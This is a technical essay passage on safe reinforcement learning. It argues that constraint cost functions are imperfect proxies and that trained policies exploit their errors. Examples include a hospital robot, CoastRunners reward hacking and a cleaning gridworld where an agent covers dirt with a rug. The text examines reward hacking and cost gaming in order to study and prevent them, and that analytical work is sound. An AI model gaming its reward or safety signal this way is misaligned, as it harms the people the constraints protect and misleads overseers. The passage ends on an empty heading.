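$$J_{c^*}(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\alpha_c}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

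Better algorithms shrink the middle term but do not change the last one. The survey derives the middle term in detail but includes no equivalent of the last.

Kushwaha and colleagues also illustrate each kind of constraint with examples from medicine, driving, finance and power supply, but two of these constraints don't limit what they are described as limiting. One is meant to limit the probability of failure. The cost is 1 when the agent enters a failure state, such as a patient's death, and 0 otherwise, and the policy must satisfy $J_c(\pi) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable probability of failure. Kushwaha and colleagues call $J_c$ "essentially" the discounted probability of failure, and a few lines later write that it corresponds to the probability directly. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, $J_c$ can be far below the probability of failure. Suppose $\gamma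 = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$, and a treatment policy leads to every patient's death at step 300. Then $J_c = 0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, so the policy satisfies the constraint. Without discounting, the expected total cost would be 1, the correct probability.

The other example is comfort in a self-driving car. To limit passengers' discomfort, Kushwaha and colleagues suggest limiting the variance of a trip's total cost, where the cost might track acceleration or jerk. Variance measures only how much the totals differ between trips, so a car that brakes and swerves equally badly on every trip has zero variance and satisfies the constraint however rough the ride. Limiting the average total as well would fix this. In both examples the cost is based on a sensible event, but the constraint adds it up in the wrong way. The survey includes no prompt for readers to check this, though it takes only a few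 lines of arithmetic.

### Where the surveys come close

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, begins with five definitions of safety. Two are general, taken from a dictionary and an encyclopaedia, and define safety as protection from harm or as control of known dangers to an acceptable level. The other three define a safe agent as one that never reaches states people have labelled unsafe, one that acts, reasons and generalises in line with human desires, or one that can always return to any state it has visited, so that its mistakes are reversible. These definitions can conflict. A robot that breaks a vase has done something irreversible, but it has not reached a state labelled unsafe if nobody gave that label to the state with the broken vase.

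Gu and colleagues describe cost as "one way of encoding safety" and then present the usual CMDP. Its cost function could encode any of the five definitions, and each would give a different set of feasible policies. The reversibility definition is the hardest to fit, because whether an agent can get back depends on its later actions as well as on the present state and action. A designer who used this definition would first have to work out, for every state, whether the agent can get back.

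Their review does name the design of cost functions as a problem, in discussing which benchmarks test algorithms fairly. They write that a loose cost may fail to keep the agent safe, that a cost that is too conservative may ruin the reward, and that researchers should give more attention to the design. However, their example of a conservative cost function is a constraint whose bound is zero or negative, which is a strict budget $d$ that could be paired with any cost function $c$. The distinction matters because lowering $d$ can't repair a wrong $c$, as the speed limit example showed.

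Gu and colleagues list the trolley problem from philosophy among their open challenges. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. They ask how a learning system should weigh the two outcomes. In a CMDP the weights would be part of $c$, so this is a question about what the true cost is, which data about trolleys can't answer.

Kushwaha and colleagues come near the subject in four places:

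- **Classifiers.** While explaining what CPO needs, they note that in complex environments the cost may come from a separate classifier, trained to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. This is a single remark, about the difficulty of getting cost estimates, and the classifier's own mistakes don't come up.
- **Hidden states.** One of their five open problems is partial observability, where a car cannot see around corners. The constraint should hold in the true state, which the car doesn't know. They describe two responses, to require safety in every state consistent with what the car has seen or to require it with high probability.
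- **Several agents.** In a team of drones, each drone may have its own local cost, while a collision depends on where two of them are. Kushwaha and colleagues call it a hard problem to design local costs whose agreement with the safety of the whole team can be proved.
- **Changing costs.** They mention work on keeping an agent safe when an adversary alters the cost function within limits.

The drone problem is the closest to a question about whether the cost function is correct. Asking whether the team is safe when every drone meets its local budget amounts to asking whether the local costs are conservative, in the sense of the previous section. But Kushwaha and colleagues judge the local costs against a global cost that is already given. Hidden states raise a different difficulty. Suppose the car estimates a 10% chance that a child is standing behind a parked van, and driving past at speed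 has a cost of 1 if the child is there. The expected cost is 0.1, which the car can weigh against the time it saves. This calculation works because $c$ covers children. If $c$ covers only vehicles, the expected cost is 0 however well the car estimates what is behind the van.

The survey's remaining open problems are avoiding all violations during training, agents that compete with one another, and environments that change over time. It covers wrong specifications under related work, where Kushwaha and colleagues describe reward specification and alignment as "complementary" to safe reinforcement learning and suggest combining the two to get agents that "both seek correct objectives and stay safe". This division assigns the reward to alignment researchers and the constraint to safety researchers, and makes neither group responsible for mistakes in the constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues also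 name two test suites that check for faulty specifications and side effects, AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife, and list both again among the available environments. Readers who follow those references will learn about the problem, but the survey doesn't connect it to the cost signal.

### One textbook, two chapters

Bista's 2026 textbook shows the contrast most clearly because it treats constraints and learned rewards in neighbouring chapters. Chapter 18 covers safe reinforcement learning, and Chapter 19 covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind many chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and the chatbot is then trained to produce high-scoring ones.

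Bista opens Chapter 18 by saying that safety is more than another term in the reward. The chapter then separates seven notions of safety, including a bound on average cost, a small probability of violation, and never leaving a safe set of states, and Bista tells designers to decide which one they need before choosing an algorithm. This is good advice about the form of the constraint, but in the drone example the costs come with their thresholds already set. Bista doesn't explain why the latency limit is 6 milliseconds rather than 5, or who would notice a latency of 5.9.

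In a worked calculation, a drone controller chooses among three actions. Each has a reward advantage $A_R$ (how much more reward it brings than average) and a latency-cost advantage $A_C$ (how much more latency cost it brings than average). The multiplier is 4, so an action's score is $A_R - 4A_C$.

| Action | $A_R$ | $A_C$ | Score | Passes the safety filter? | Bista's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
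| Move to the busy area at high power | 5.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 | No | Rejected or modified |
| Hover with moderate settings | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | Yes | Selected |
| Move to the charger | 0.7 | −0.5 | 2.7 | Yes | Safe fallback |

The text describes the selected action as the best one after the cost penalty and safety filter are applied, but by the stated score the best action would be the charger. The ranking also depends heavily on the cost estimates. If the latency meter missed some of the slowest users and the busy-area action came out at $A_C = 0.4$ instead of 1.4, its score would be $5.2 - 1.6 = 3.6$, the highest of the three, and only the safety filter could rule it out.

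That filter uses a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that the designers write to be non-negative wherever they consider the system safe. The filter changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep $h$ from falling too quickly. In one of Bista's exercises, $h$ is 0.5 now and may lose at most a fifth of its value per step, so the next value must be at least 0.4. The filter reacts faster than a multiplier and can protect the system during training. But $h$, like the cost function, is taken as given, and the filter can protect only what $h$ describes.

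Chapter 18 ends with six limitations, a table of eight common failures and 15 exercises. The limitations include violations during training, barriers that no available action can satisfy, errors in the model of the system's dynamics, and unforeseen conditions after deployment. None of the six concerns a cost function that measures the wrong thing. The table pairs each symptom with a likely cause and something to inspect. For example, when reward improves while violations persist, the student should check the multiplier, the cost advantage and the budget. When a policy is safe in simulation but unsafe in deployment, Bista gives the likely cause as disturbances or uncertainty missing from the simulator, and the suggested checks include randomising simulator conditions. A wrong cost function could produce the same symptom, since cost would be low in the simulator while people still got hurt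 in deployment. A student who followed the table would randomise conditions such as friction and wind, then retrain with the same wrong cost function and get the same kind of policy.

The chapter comes closer to this problem in two places. Bista warns that a policy learned from a fixed set of past data can be unsafe if "safety labels are missing", and the table of failures lists hidden constraint labels as a reason why such a policy fails in use. Both concern data that lacks the cost information the learner needs. Wrong labels are a harder case, because nothing in the data marks them as wrong.

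Bista also recommends evaluating a safe policy by its reward and eight safety measurements: the total cost, the rate of violations, the worst violation, the excess cost during training, the share of actions the filter accepts, how often the filter intervenes, the time to recover after a warning, and the risk in the worst cases. These would catch many unsafe policies that look safe when judged only by average reward and average cost. But each safety measurement relies on the given cost, the chosen safe set or the filter, so a robot that breaks a vase can score perfectly on all eight if nobody included the vase in the cost.

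The tone changes in chapter 19, where Bista calls a reward model "only a proxy for human preference" and gives a whole section to reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that score well but that people don't like. A table lists five sources of error in the preference data, each with a remedy. For example, raters may prefer longer answers, so designers should control for length. Bista's evaluation measures include fresh human comparisons and prompts written to provoke failures. Bista notes that the reward model's own score tracks progress in training but is not sufficient, and warns never to evaluate a system only with the reward model it trained on, because that means "evaluating the optimizer with the proxy it was trained to exploit". Bista begins the limitations section by stating that reward models are proxies.

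All of this applies to a cost signal, because a policy under a constraint also optimises against a number that stands for something else. The passage linking the two chapters suggests why the warnings appear only in the second. Bista presents RLHF as a different kind of safety problem, in which the boundary between safe and unsafe is "partly social rather than purely physical", and recommends "preferences for soft judgment, formal methods for hard safety" when a system needs both. The reasoning seems to be that physical quantities come from instruments, and so don't need the suspicion that human judgement does. But instruments have blind spots, and someone chose which quantity to measure. The latency threshold in chapter 18, for example, is physical and exact, but it stands in for whether an emergency call gets through.

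Other teaching material does name the problem. A 2024 ethics lecture in CS221, Stanford's introductory course on artificial intelligence, has the term "constraint hacking" on one slide. Research benchmarks tend to place the misspecification in the reward. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues built test problems whose reward is deliberately out of line with the safety constraints. Their method, VSRL, avoided all unsafe behaviour on these problems, which was possible because the constraints were correct. The result is good evidence that a correct constraint can prevent unsafe behaviour despite a misleading reward, but a student could easily take it as evidence that constraints solve misspecification in general.

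### Reasons for taking the cost as given

Authors who skip the question have reasons, some of them good. One is that constraints are easier to state than reward weights. Bista warns that an agent may accept a collision with a penalty of 100 if it expects to gain more elsewhere. Suppose a shortcut earns the hospital robot 3 extra units per trip and leads to a collision on 2% of trips. The expected penalty is 2, so the robot takes the shortcut. Doubling the penalty stops it, but the robot will still take a quieter route that earns the same 3 units and leads to a collision on 1% of trips. With a budget of one collision per 1,000 trips, the designers can specify what they want without referring to how much the shortcut earns. The experiments by Roy and colleagues, where almost no penalty settings worked, support this.

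A budget is easier to choose than a penalty, but both need something that detects collisions, and the same detector would serve for either, with the same blind spots. Roy and colleagues' requirements were unusually easy to write as costs because the simulator could check exactly whether the agent was looking at the marker or standing on forbidden terrain. No proxy was needed. The failed runs are strong evidence against tuning penalties by hand, but they have no bearing on cases where designers want fewer injuries and can only count contacts.

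A related defence is that engineers often know the limits already. Kushwaha and colleagues list many such limits, including the torque a robot's motors can bear, the altitude range a drone may use, the voltage range of a power grid, the maximum pressure in a chemical reactor, and the largest dose of a drug. The defence holds up well for some of these. Too much torque can ruin a motor in one step, and the motor's rating gives the limit, so a cost for exceeding it is close to the harm it is meant to prevent. Cases like this make up a large part of industrial control, and a course for control engineers could reasonably spend little time on whether the cost function is correct.

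But each limit protects against one harm. A robot arm can stay within its torque limit and still crush a hand, because the limit protects the motor. A drone inside its altitude range can still fly over a crowd. A limit on each dose does not prevent doses just below it from building up over a week. The most serious items in the same survey have no rating. One is a patient dying or reaching a "critical medical condition", and a hospital has to decide which conditions count and over how many days after treatment. Known limits are useful in a cost function, but the designers still need to ask which harms have no written limit.

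Formal specification looks like a stronger answer. Designers write a rule in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold over time, instead of assigning a number to each step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the pattern "always avoid region X unless Y happens". A program can translate such a rule into a cost, or into a shield that blocks any action that would break it. Wachi and colleagues value this approach because it lets people put their knowledge directly into the learning problem. It also removes some sources of error, because the rule has one meaning, two engineers can check that they agree on it, and a shield doesn't average one bad episode with 39 good ones.

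In the hospital, the rule might be that the robot never enters the corridor while a patient is there. Logic defines "never" and "while", but identifying a "patient" depends on a camera and a trained detector. If the detector misses people in wheelchairs, the shield lets the robot enter while they are there, even though its logic is correct. The rule also doesn't cover the lobby. A formal method can show that a policy satisfies the rule under a model of the environment, but not that the rule captures what the hospital cares about.

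Another reason is that researchers need a common problem to compare algorithms. If each group changed the hazards, nobody could tell whether a new multiplier rule was better. Benchmarks therefore fix the cost function, and software libraries supply it with the environment. Wachi and colleagues say that the easiest way to start is with the algorithms in these libraries, most of which bound the total cost of an episode, either on average or with certainty. Fixing the cost is sensible for research on algorithms, but it means that students first practise safe reinforcement learning on tasks in which the cost is correct by definition. When the baseline algorithms did badly on Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues concluded that the field needed stronger or better-tuned algorithms. They were right about that benchmark, but a student who has worked only on such benchmarks will tend to draw the same conclusion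 on other tasks, even when the cost function is wrong.

The broadest defence of taking the cost function as given is the division of labour. Doctors, engineers and regulators know about harm, specialists in optimisation know about algorithms, and a CMDP lets the first group define the cost while the second designs algorithms that work with it. Linear programming textbooks likewise don't explain how to measure the price of steel. The comparison is fair up to a point. A textbook chapter can't teach hospital safety, and the theory of CMDPs is useful because it works for any cost.

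The textbook picture, in which work moves once from formulation to optimisation, breaks down because a trained policy changes which parts of the cost function matter. An error in the price of steel stays the same size whatever the factory does, but an error in a cost function may be negligible until the new policy moves to where it is large, as the robot did along the glass partition. The people who wrote the cost function can't know in advance which entries need the most care, and the people who run the optimiser are the first to see where the policy goes, so the work has to pass back and forth between them.

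The specifier also hands over a single cost function $c$ and budget $d$, even when the harm might follow any of three measures. A CMDP allows several constraints, so designers with candidate costs $c_1, c_2, c_3$, all in the same units, can require $J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d$ for each. Every feasible policy is then safe if the true cost is one of the candidates, or any weighted average of them, and $d$ is the amount of it they accept. This usually reduces reward, and the multipliers show which constraints are responsible. Kushwaha and colleagues restate the standard result that a constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality at the optimum. If the multiplier for $c_2$ is zero, dropping $c_2$ would gain no reward, so the designers can leave it in without checking whether the harm follows it. If the multiplier for $c_3$ is large, the robot is giving up many deliveries to guard against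 a harm that may not follow $c_3$, and the designers would gain more from spending a week watching patients in the corridor to find out than from improving the optimiser.

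## How policies exploit errors in the cost signal

Training tends to lead a policy towards the errors in its cost function, as it led the hospital robot to the glass partition. An algorithm that optimises reward under a cost budget favours behaviour whose harm the cost function underestimates, because that behaviour uses less of the budget than it should. The result is cost gaming, in which a policy satisfies the constraint on the given cost while the true cost stays high.

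Researchers know of policies exploiting errors mainly in rewards rather than costs. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent's developers assumed that the game's score would reflect finishing the race, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

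*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) lists constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward. But an agent with a limit on crashes per race can still circle the lagoon while crashing less often, and somebody has to define and count the crashes. There is also a general argument that agents can game costs as they game rewards. A constrained problem can be rewritten as an unconstrained one whose single reward includes the cost, and maximising that reward favours harm that the cost misses.

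### The constrained optimum maximises a penalised reward

Write $\pi^*$ for the best feasible policy. At any multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ its Lagrangian is at least $J_r(\pi^*)$, because a feasible policy has no overspending to pay for. The maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is therefore at least $J_r(\pi^*)$ too. Strong duality means that at some multiplier $\lambda^*$ the maximum is exactly $J_r(\pi^*)$, and then

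$$J_r(\pi^*) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda^*) \;\ge\; L(\pi^*,\lambda^*) = J_r(\pi^*) - \lambda^*\bigl(J_c(\pi^*) - d\bigr) \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities are equalities. Therefore $\pi^*$ maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ and is an optimal policy for the ordinary reward $r - \lambda^* c$. The equalities also imply that $\lambda^*(J_c(\pi^*) - d) = 0$, so the multiplier is zero unless $\pi^*$ uses the whole budget $d$.

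Strong duality holds under mild conditions. Altman proved it for finite CMDPs under Slater's condition (cited in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, 2021). Slater's condition requires at least one policy whose total cost is strictly below the budget. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved strong duality for continuous states and actions in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), provided that rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds.

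Their proof considers how the best achievable reward changes with the budget. Some policy has an occupancy measure halfway between those of the best policies for budgets of 0.2 and 0.4, so its reward is halfway between theirs and its cost is at most 0.3. The curve of best reward against budget therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Such a curve has a straight line that touches it at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else, and the slope of that line is $\lambda^*$.

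*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) argues that the result may not hold when the policy has to cope with the worst of several possible transition models.

But a policy that maximises $r - \lambda^* c$ need not solve the constrained problem, even in simple cases. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third. If all three regions have equal weight in the combined reward, every policy earns the same, including one that stays in the first region forever. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removes such ties by adding a strictly convex penalty, which gives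 the constrained and penalised problems the same unique solution. The argument about gaming doesn't need this addition, because it relies only on the fact that a solution to the constrained problem also solves the penalised one.

### What a policy gains from harm that the cost misses

The sum $r - \lambda^* c$, which includes the cost $c$, is itself a reward that people designed, so designers who would not trust a hand-written reward have no better reason to trust this one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) argues that there is "no reason why safety cost design is any less challenging" than reward design, especially when people are unsure what counts as safe behaviour.

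The effect of an error in $c$ becomes visible if we split the penalised total in two:

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi) = \underbrace{J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_{c^*}(\pi)}_{\text{total with the true cost}} + \;\lambda\,\underbrace{\bigl(J_{c^*}(\pi) - J_c(\pi)\bigr)}_{\text{harm the cost misses}}.$$

Missed harm enters the total with a plus sign. If two policies earn the same reward and do the same true harm, the one with more missed harm has the higher total, by $\lambda$ for each additional unit missed. The agent can exploit the error without knowing about it or intending to, because the learning algorithm keeps whatever raises the total. Errors that overstate harm steer the policy away from the affected behavior, which loses reward but hurts nobody directly. The bonus for missed harm also grows with the multiplier $\lambda$, so errors matter more when a constraint is harder to satisfy.

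A policy trained on a flawed signal may or may not learn to exploit the flaw. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others, who wrote flawed rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some runs, the true reward rose along with the flawed one and then collapsed suddenly. Because the researchers chose the flaws and tested rewards rather than costs, these results don't show how often agents exploit errors in cost signals in practice.

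### Three routes to the wards

Suppose the hospital robot can take its parcels from the pharmacy to the wards by three routes. Each trip has no effect on later trips, so a policy is the share of trips on each route, and totals can be given as averages per trip. The budget is 0.1 for both the measured cost and the true harm.

| Route | Reward | True harm | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, through the corridor | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
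| Second, past a glass-walled day room | 9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Third, through the service tunnel | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The measurements are right for the first and third routes. On the second, the scanner misses five sixths of the harm.

With no constraint, the robot always takes the first route, earning 10 and doing 0.5 units of harm per trip. Under the constraint, it always takes the second, which earns 9 and uses the budget exactly. No feasible policy earns more. With a multiplier of 10, the three routes score 5, 8 and 4 after the penalty, and adding $\lambda d = 1$ to the highest score gives an upper limit of 9 for every feasible policy. But the second route's true harm is 0.6 per trip, so adding the constraint makes the robot earn less and hurt people more.

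With a correct cost, the robot would take the first route on 20% of trips and the third on the other 80%. That policy earns $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$ and does 0.1 units of harm per trip on average. The matching multiplier is 12, the reward gained per unit of extra harm in moving from the third route to the first. Subtracting 12 times the true harm from each route's reward gives scores of 4, 1.8 and 4, so the robot never takes the second route. With the measured cost, the scores are 4, 7.8 and 4. The second route's score is 6 points higher because the measured cost misses 0.5 units of its harm, and each unit lowers the score by 12.

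The training log would not look alarming. The multiplier starts at zero and rises while the robot exceeds the budget on the first route. Once it passes 2.5, the second route scores higher, the measured cost equals the budget, and the multiplier stops moving. With the correct cost, the multiplier would hover around 12 while the robot switched between the first and third routes, much as the delivery robot cycled in and out of the corridor. The gamed run would therefore show a higher reward, a steadier multiplier and a measured cost that stays at the budget.

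Data from before the training would not have helped much either. If staff had driven the robot by the first route on 80% of trips, the second on 1% and the third on 19%, the measured cost and the true harm would correlate at about 0.97. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues built around this kind of case. A proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's data is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Here the unconstrained robot is a natural comparison. The constrained robot earns less reward and causes more harm, so it is worse however the designers weigh the two.

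Tightening the budget to 0.05 is not enough. The robot then splits its trips evenly between the second and third routes, earns 6.5 and does 0.3 units of harm, still three times the limit. Each unit of measured cost corresponds to six units of harm on the second route and to no more than six on any other. A budget of $d$ therefore guarantees that harm stays within the limit if $6d \le 0.1$, so the budget can be at most $1/60$, or about 0.017. At that budget the robot takes the second route on one trip in six and earns $4 + 5/6 \approx 4.83$.

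So a smaller budget can restore safety in this example, but the designers would need to know about the factor of six to choose it, and they would still lose some reward. The robot earns 4.83 instead of 5.2 because it uses its whole harm allowance on the second route. Compared with the tunnel, that route gains about 8.3 units of reward per unit of harm, while the first route would gain 12.

Tightening the budget only partway can also increase harm. As the budget falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the robot moves its trips from the first route to the second, and the harm rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The harm doesn't fall back to 0.5 until the budget reaches about 0.083, so any budget between about 0.083 and 0.5 leaves patients worse off than no constraint.

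### Where a constraint is more forgiving than a reward

Unlike errors in the reward, errors in the cost affect the policy only while the constraint binds. If the best unconstrained policy stays below the budget, $\lambda^*$ is zero and the bonus for missed harm disappears. Errors in $c$ then don't change the outcome, as long as that policy's measured cost stays under budget.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post about a paper of the same name, describes training as a path through the solid of occupancy measures, always in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path meets a face of the solid, it has to turn and run along the face, and the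 true reward may then start to fall.

A budget adds one more face to the feasible set. Errors in $c$ don't affect the direction of the optimization path until it reaches this face. The path then runs along the plane $J_c = d$, whose orientation depends on $c$, and the true cost can keep rising while the given cost stays at $d$.

This difference is less reassuring than it seems. Designers usually add a constraint because the unconstrained policy would violate it, so constraints that matter tend to bind. A constraint may also be slack because the cost signal is wrong. If the scanner reported 0.05 for the first route instead of 0.5, the robot would take that route on every trip and do 0.5 units of harm, and the multiplier would stay at zero. In the extreme case, the cost function omits the harm entirely.

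The same post proposes stopping training as soon as some true reward within an assumed angle of the proxy could begin to fall. In the comments, one reader objected that this would stop training too early to be useful. Another objected that the serious cases don't involve a proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere. When the British paid a bounty for dead snakes, people started farming snakes, and the number of dead snakes no longer had anything to do with the bounty's purpose. The second objection applies well to cost signals, since the glass-blind scanner was right on 99.9% of the old robot's steps.

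The other difference from a reward concerns what the signal has to get right. An optimiser uses a reward to compare every policy with every other, so any mistake in the ranking could matter. A constraint only divides policies into those that pass and those that fail. Skalse and colleagues' work helps to state this exactly. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

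$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is an improvement under one function and a loss under the other. The definition also applies to costs, because a cost is a reward with its sign changed.

Their main theorem shows that unhackable pairs of functions are rare. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that from some policy one can adjust every action probability slightly in any direction and stay in the set. Then two unhackable functions must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. Policies with equal value under one function lie on a plane in the space of occupancy measures. If the two functions' planes are not parallel, some small step from an interior point increases one function and decreases the other, so the pair is hackable.

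Considering only nearly optimal policies, or policies that rarely randomise, doesn't help, because those sets have volume too. For any finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function has a second reward function that never reverses the first one's ranking of two policies but turns some strict rankings into ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on a single line.

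Any imperfect proxy for a reward therefore ranks some pair of policies that an agent can learn in the opposite order to the true reward. For a constraint, such a reversal can be harmless. The robot with the speed limit of 1.0 metres per second may exceed that limit on 2.5% of steps, and the accepted average harm is 0.002. One policy drives at 1.4 metres per second on 2% of its steps and slowly otherwise, which gives a cost of 0.02 and an average harm of 0.0002. Another drives at 2.0 metres per second on 1% of its steps, with a cost of 0.01 and an average harm of 0.0004. The pair is hackable because the second policy is safer according to the cost but the first is safer according to the true harm. But both policies meet both limits, and because this cost is conservative, every other policy within the budget also keeps its average harm within the accepted level.

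Apart from special cases such as a budget of zero, a cost that gives exactly the same feasible set as the true cost also has the same budget plane, so the two rank all policies alike. A designer who wants the exact feasible set must therefore meet the strict requirement in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, but has a much wider choice of cost functions if a smaller feasible set is acceptable.

Some errors in the cost signal also have no effect when the set of policies is finite. Suppose the scanner reported 0.2 for the second route, a third of the true harm, and the robot had to pick one route and keep to it. Only the tunnel would be within the limit under either the measured cost or the true harm, so the error would not change the robot's choice. If the robot could randomise, it would take the second route on half of its trips and do an average of 0.3 units of harm per trip.

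Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, since two functions may be hackable only because of some elaborate policy that training would never reach. Their theorem still rules out a general assurance that an imperfect signal is safe to optimise.

### Thresholds

A 0/1 cost assigns the same value to all states on the same side of its threshold. Skalse and colleagues show with a small example that such a simplification is hackable. The true reward rises and falls smoothly along a line, and the proxy is a step function with a similar outline. An agent can stay put or split its time between two neighbouring positions. The step function favours staying, even though splitting earns more true reward.

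The robot's speed limit of 1.5 has the same flaw. A robot that drives at 0.5 on 90% of its steps and at 2.0 on the rest causes an average harm of 0.004, less than half that of a robot that always drives at 1.4. Yet the first robot would exceed any budget below 10% of steps, while the second would stay within it.

Once a step counts as a violation under a threshold, making it worse adds nothing to the cost, so a policy often minimises cost by breaking the rule badly but briefly. The original corridor cost, for example, is 1 for every step in the corridor. If the corridor is 20 metres long and a step lasts one second, a robot that crosses at 0.5 metres per second incurs a cost of 40, and one that crosses at 2.0 incurs 10. With the harms used for the speed limit, 0 per step at the lower speed and 0.04 at the higher, the slow crossing does no harm and the fast one does 0.4. A multiplier that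 increases the penalty for corridor steps therefore makes the robot speed up among patients who are learning to walk.

Counting events has a similar effect. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and a proxy that values each room at 1. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, by 2 to 1, although their true value is only 2.5. The same error can occur with harms to a patient, if a scrape has a harm of 1, a bump 1.5 and a blow 3. A collision counter that adds 1 for each contact rates one blow as less harmful than a scrape and a bump together, so a robot trained to minimize the count has an incentive to cause the blow instead when it can.

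Grading the cost removes much of this problem. Suppose the designers know that harm per step is at most 0.01 between 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second and at most 0.04 above that, and they use these bounds as the cost, with a budget of 0.002. This cost is conservative, and it lets the robot drive at 1.4 metres per second on up to 20% of its steps. With a single 0/1 threshold at 1.0, the largest conservative budget is 5% of steps, because the designers must assume that every violation happens at full speed. Grading has two drawbacks. The budget can no longer be read as a rate, which was one of Roy and colleagues' reasons for preferring 0/1 costs, and someone has to estimate the harm in each speed band.

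### A cost that lists the known exploits

Constraints can also compensate for a flawed reward if the cost describes the ways agents exploit it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this in a world small enough for students to rebuild. The grid has 25 cells, four containing dirt and one containing a disposal bin. A robot can move in four directions, vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time, empty it into the bin, or cover dirt with a rug.

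The training reward comes from a simulated sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, while the true score counts deliveries to the bin. Picking up dirt and covering it with a rug both raise the sensor count by 1. Osei first compared the two measures by running two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt had a sensor count of 24.0 and a true score of 0, and the one that always used the bin had 23.9 and 3.6.

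Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action, for 500 episodes of 40 steps. The reward was the sensor reward plus a bonus for moving towards dirt that leaves the best policy unchanged. The trained policy covered two cells, delivered nothing, and ended with a sensor count of 23. To repair this, Osei added a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt and 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the last step, with a fixed multiplier of 2. After 800 episodes, the policy covered nothing, delivered two of the four units of dirt, and again ended with a sensor count of 23.

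This cost measures the flaw in the reward exactly. In any episode, the rise in the sensor count satisfies

$$\text{proxy total} = \text{true total} + \text{cost total}.$$

The proof follows each unit of dirt that the robot handles. If the robot covers it, the proxy and the cost each rise by 1. If the robot delivers it, the proxy and the true score each rise by 1. If the robot picks it up and never delivers it, the proxy rises by 1 at the pickup and the cost rises by 1 at the end. These are the only possible outcomes, and the robot carries one unit at a time, so nothing counts twice.

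By this identity, the proxy minus the cost is the true score, so a multiplier of 1 would make the penalised reward equal the true reward, apart from discounting. The identity also guarantees that if a rule keeps the total cost from exceeding $K$, by ending the episode or blocking actions, the true total is at least the proxy total minus $K$ in every episode. Osei proves this guarantee but did not train an agent under such a hard limit.

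The guarantee holds because Osei knew both exploits when writing the cost. If the sensor could not detect the cell under the robot, parking on a dirty cell at the end would add 1 to the proxy and nothing to the true score or the cost. The identity would be off by 1, and training the robot to avoid the other two exploits would create a new incentive to park there. Nobody can list the exploits of a real hospital sensor in advance with the same confidence, and a cost learned from people can also have gaps that a policy exploits.

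The experiment is limited evidence. Osei trained and tested both agents on one layout, and the repaired robot left half of the dirt undelivered. Besides the cost signal, the repaired robot had help from demonstrations of genuine cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, where newer data overwrote the demonstrations, its true score drifted back towards the unrepaired robot's.

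Osei's numbers also don't quite agree with the text. Osei describes the repaired policy as free of both exploits, but reports a total cost of 1 for it and no covered cells, so it ended the episode with dirt still on board. This may be because the network's input includes no clock, so the robot cannot tell when an episode is about to end. For the unrepaired robot, Osei reports a proxy total of 2, but a grid that starts with 20 clean cells would then end with 22, not 23.

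### Cheating by language-model agents

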